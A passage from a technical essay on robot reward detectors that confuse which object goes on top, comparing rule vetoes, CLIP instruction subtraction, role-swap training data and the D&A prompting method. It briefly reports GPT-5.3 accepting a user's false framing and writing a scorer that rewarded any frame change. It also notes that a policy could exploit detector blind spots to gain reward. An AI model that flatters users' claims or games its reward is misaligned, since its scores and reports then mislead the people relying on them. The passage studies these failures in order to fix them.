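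This approach works when the positions are exact, as the stacking experiments with true rewards showed. In a real kitchen, a camera system has to estimate them, and hidden or transparent objects could cause errors. Someone also has to write a rule for each relation, and a program has to translate each sentence into the right order of objects. FLUX's language model swapped the roles in six of ten sentences that named the reference object first, so the translation needs to be tested separately.

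A rule for one relation can also supplement a learned reward without replacing it. The reward could stay as it is unless the rule detects the reversed stack, in which case it becomes zero:

$$R' = R\,\big(1-\text{above}(\text{block},\text{cup})\big) .$$

Unlike the failed rule about moving objects, this rule can't cancel the reward for a correct stack, because the block can't be both above and below the cup. The robot keeps its partial credit for grasping and lifting the cup. The combination is untested, and because it checks only the relation, it would still miss a robot that moved the wrong object into the right arrangement.

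### Subtracting the opposite instruction

Another repair scores each image under the requested instruction and under its opposite, and uses the difference. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for CLIP that also subtracts the starting image $x_0$. With $l$ for the instruction and $l'$ for its opposite, the reward for image $x$ is

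$$r(x) = \big(g(x)-g(x_0)\big)\cdot\big(f(l)-f(l')\big) ,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the text and image encoders. Their example of an opposite pair is "open microwave" and "close microwave".

For the cup and the block, $l'$ is the instruction with the nouns exchanged. Let $x_1$ be the right stack and $x_2$ the reversed one. The starting image cancels, and the margin between them is

$$r(x_1)-r(x_2) = \big(g(x_1)-g(x_2)\big)\cdot\big(f(l)-f(l')\big) .$$

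This is the gap $G$ from the role-swap test, apart from the scaling of the vectors, so the subtraction can't add sensitivity to roles. If the text vector is a plain sum with one vector per word, the reward is zero for every image. The formula could work well on a microwave, because "open" and "close" are different words, and still be useless for the two stacks.

The formula needs only an opposite instruction, and four scores from a role-swap test show in advance whether it can help, but little evidence supports it. Adeniji and colleagues found that this reward and two others were noisy even over an expert's successful run, so they used such rewards only for early practice, with an exploration bonus, and then trained the robot on hand-written task rewards. With Robometer, a similar subtraction ranked most wrong-drawer runs above successes. A trained map on the text vectors, like the one that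 repaired CLIP's confusion about colors, might make $G$ positive, but it would need training examples of the relation.

### Training on exchanged roles

Adding such examples to a detector's training data is the most direct repair. Zhang and colleagues train their reward model with a loss that already has a place for them. For an instruction $l$, a matching video $o$ of $T$ frames and a mismatched video $o'$ of the same length, its main part is

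$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},l)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o'_{1:t},l)^2 .$$

The first sum teaches the model that progress rises steadily to 1 in a successful video, and the second teaches it that progress stays at 0 in a mismatched one. Zhang and colleagues use unrelated videos as mismatches, and the model can usually recognize these by the objects in them. To teach roles, the mismatched video for "put the cup on the block" should show the block being put on the cup.

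The training data must include videos of both stacks, the cup on the block and the block on the cup. If it contained only cups on blocks, "put the block on the cup" would always be a wrong instruction, and the model could learn to reject that sentence without using the video. This is the same shortcut that inflated CLIP's gains from swapped captions. When the video of each stack is paired with both instructions, every video and every sentence appears in one right pair and one wrong pair, so the model has to judge them together.

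*CounterAlign* (2026) applies a related idea to the robot's actions. It pairs an expert's actions with mismatched instructions, learns a reward from these pairs, and uses that reward to train a policy on recorded data. This made the policy more robust to changes in object positions and tasks. To address swapped roles, the mismatched instructions would have to include the original instruction with its roles reversed.

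Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' results suggest that a few staged failures may be enough. They fine-tuned Robometer on five or ten recordings per task from each source, then used it to train a real robot to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. Hand-guided failures gave the best average, but the sources that took less effort came close.

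None of these failures exchanged two objects' roles. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the failures, because the fine-tuning data included successes too and no version was trained on successes alone. A person also labeled each attempt as a success or failure, and this label was part of the reward. Better scores on recorded runs predicted the robot's success only loosely, so a developer who adds reversed stacks to the training data should afterwards repeat the check on the policy's own runs.

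Models that accept examples in the prompt may not need retraining. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, showed a vision-language model videos of real robot failures before asking it to score new videos. This reduced serious false positives and brought the model's rankings closer to human judgments. They argue that failures made by editing successes can't replace real ones, because they don't reproduce the mistakes robots make when reacting to a scene. This objection seems weaker for role reversal, since a staged stack looks much like one that a policy built by mistake.

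A detector can also overfit its training examples. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adapt2Reward* that a model trained only to separate successes from failures may favor the successes it has seen and reject everything else. They group similar failures and learn a separate text prompt for each group. Reversed stacks would form their own group only if the data contained enough of them. A developer should therefore keep some pairs of objects out of training and run the role-swap test on those pairs.

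### Asking which object is on top

Current general models may not need retraining if a developer asks them a better question. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was "unfolding the shirt", and asked for a score at each moment. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames. Memmel and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to accept what the user says.

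The D&A method separates description from assessment. In the first call, the model lists the objects in the instruction and the video, including irrelevant ones. In the second, it describes what the robot did, using this list but not the instruction. In the third, it reads the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment.

This division works well for detecting role reversal. The list shows that a cup and a block are involved but not which should go on top, so the description can't just repeat the instruction. If the description reads "the robot places the block on the cup", the last call only has to compare that sentence with the instruction.

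Describing the video before scoring it helped only with the list. Memmel and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts. Asking for scores directly, without a description, gave 0.486. Describing the video first without the list gave 0.457, even when the model also wrote down a standard for success, because the descriptions often left out or failed to identify the relevant objects. With the list, the result was 0.626.

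D&A also worked as a reward when a real robot had to put fruit in a bowl. The starting policy kept grasping an ice cream cone and succeeded in only 10% of attempts. D&A gave these wrong-object runs no reward, and success rose to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, which gave high rewards to both successes and failures, the success rate ended at 5%. However, a banana and an ice cream cone are easy to tell apart, and the robot didn't have to distinguish two roles.

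A developer could go further and ask only "Which object is resting on the other?", then let a program compare the answer with the instruction. This needs a clear view of the finished stack and a reliable reading of the sentence. If the model names the wrong object in 5% of reversed stacks and the program independently misreads 2% of instructions, about 7% of reversed stacks would pass. That is low enough to give a large average margin, but if the model's errors all come from one camera angle or one position on the table, a policy could learn to build its reversed stacks there. D&A is weak on details that are hard to put into words, such as exact distances. This may affect goals like "slightly to the left of", but "on top of" is easy to put into words.
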